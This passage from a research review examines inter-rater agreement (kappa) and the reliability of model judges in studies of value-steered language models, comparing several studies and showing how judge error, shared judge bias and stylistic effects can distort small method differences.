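κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In their test of VIAS, Mittal and colleagues had two people label whether answers complied with each relevant value. The two agreed on 76.6% of 248 labels. But about 80% of the labels were "complies", so they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.40. If the labels had been evenly split, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.53.

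Other studies report higher figures. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people marked which values were present in 240 texts.

| Study | What people had to decide | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether an answer favours the target value | 0.90 |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Whether a value is present in a text | 0.81 |
| *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* | How reasonable the labels on the Reddit posts are, from 1 to 5 | 0.71 for values, 0.70 for verdicts |
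| Chetvergov and colleagues | Which of ten values is the main one | 0.58 |
| Mittal and colleagues | Whether an answer complies with each relevant value | 0.25 |

The studies use different versions of kappa and different texts, so the exact order of their agreement scores means little. But people agreed best on the simplest question, whether an answer leans towards one value, which is also the least informative about a profile. The judge's agreement with people follows the same pattern, at 0.88 for Jin and colleagues but only 0.40 and 0.43 for Mittal and colleagues. Intensity scores have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues' ranking method beat direct ratings on only 60% to 79% of the texts, depending on which model gave the ratings.

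If the judge's mistakes are random, they mostly shrink real differences. For example, if it passes 90% of the answers that comply and 30% of those that don't, a true improvement of 10 points shows up as 6. Steering that changes how an answer sounds is a worse problem, because it can raise the score without improving the advice. If 30% of the answers fail to comply, and new wording raises the share of these that the judge passes by mistake from 30% to 40%, the score rises by 3 points. VIAS with a prompt beats the prompt alone by about that much on Mistral (3.1 points) and by less on Qwen (2.3).

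Mittal and colleagues checked these results with a second judge. The differences became 1.9 and 1.8 points and still weren't statistically significant. The 12.1-point advantage on Phi only fell to 11.9. A large difference can evidently remain when the judge changes, but differences of 2 or 3 points are weak grounds for preferring a method.

The second judge was also much stricter, rating the compliance of the unsteered models 16 to 17 points lower than the first judge did. A judge's strictness affects measures of how precisely a model hits a fixed target more than it affects comparisons between methods, where it mostly cancels out if the same judge scores both. If the job-seeker's profile calls for a security rating of 5, for example, a judge that rates everything half a point low adds half a point of error to a perfect answer.

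Adding more judge models may not solve this, because they can share the same mistakes. On the answers people had labelled, the two judges agreed with each other at 0.71, well above either judge's agreement with either person (0.27 to 0.43). Contreras found a related pattern when models described how responsive they are to users. These self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. This is one result from 25 models, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). But if it holds more widely, an experimenter who checks steered questionnaire answers against a judge model could find good agreement where people reading the same answers would see little change.
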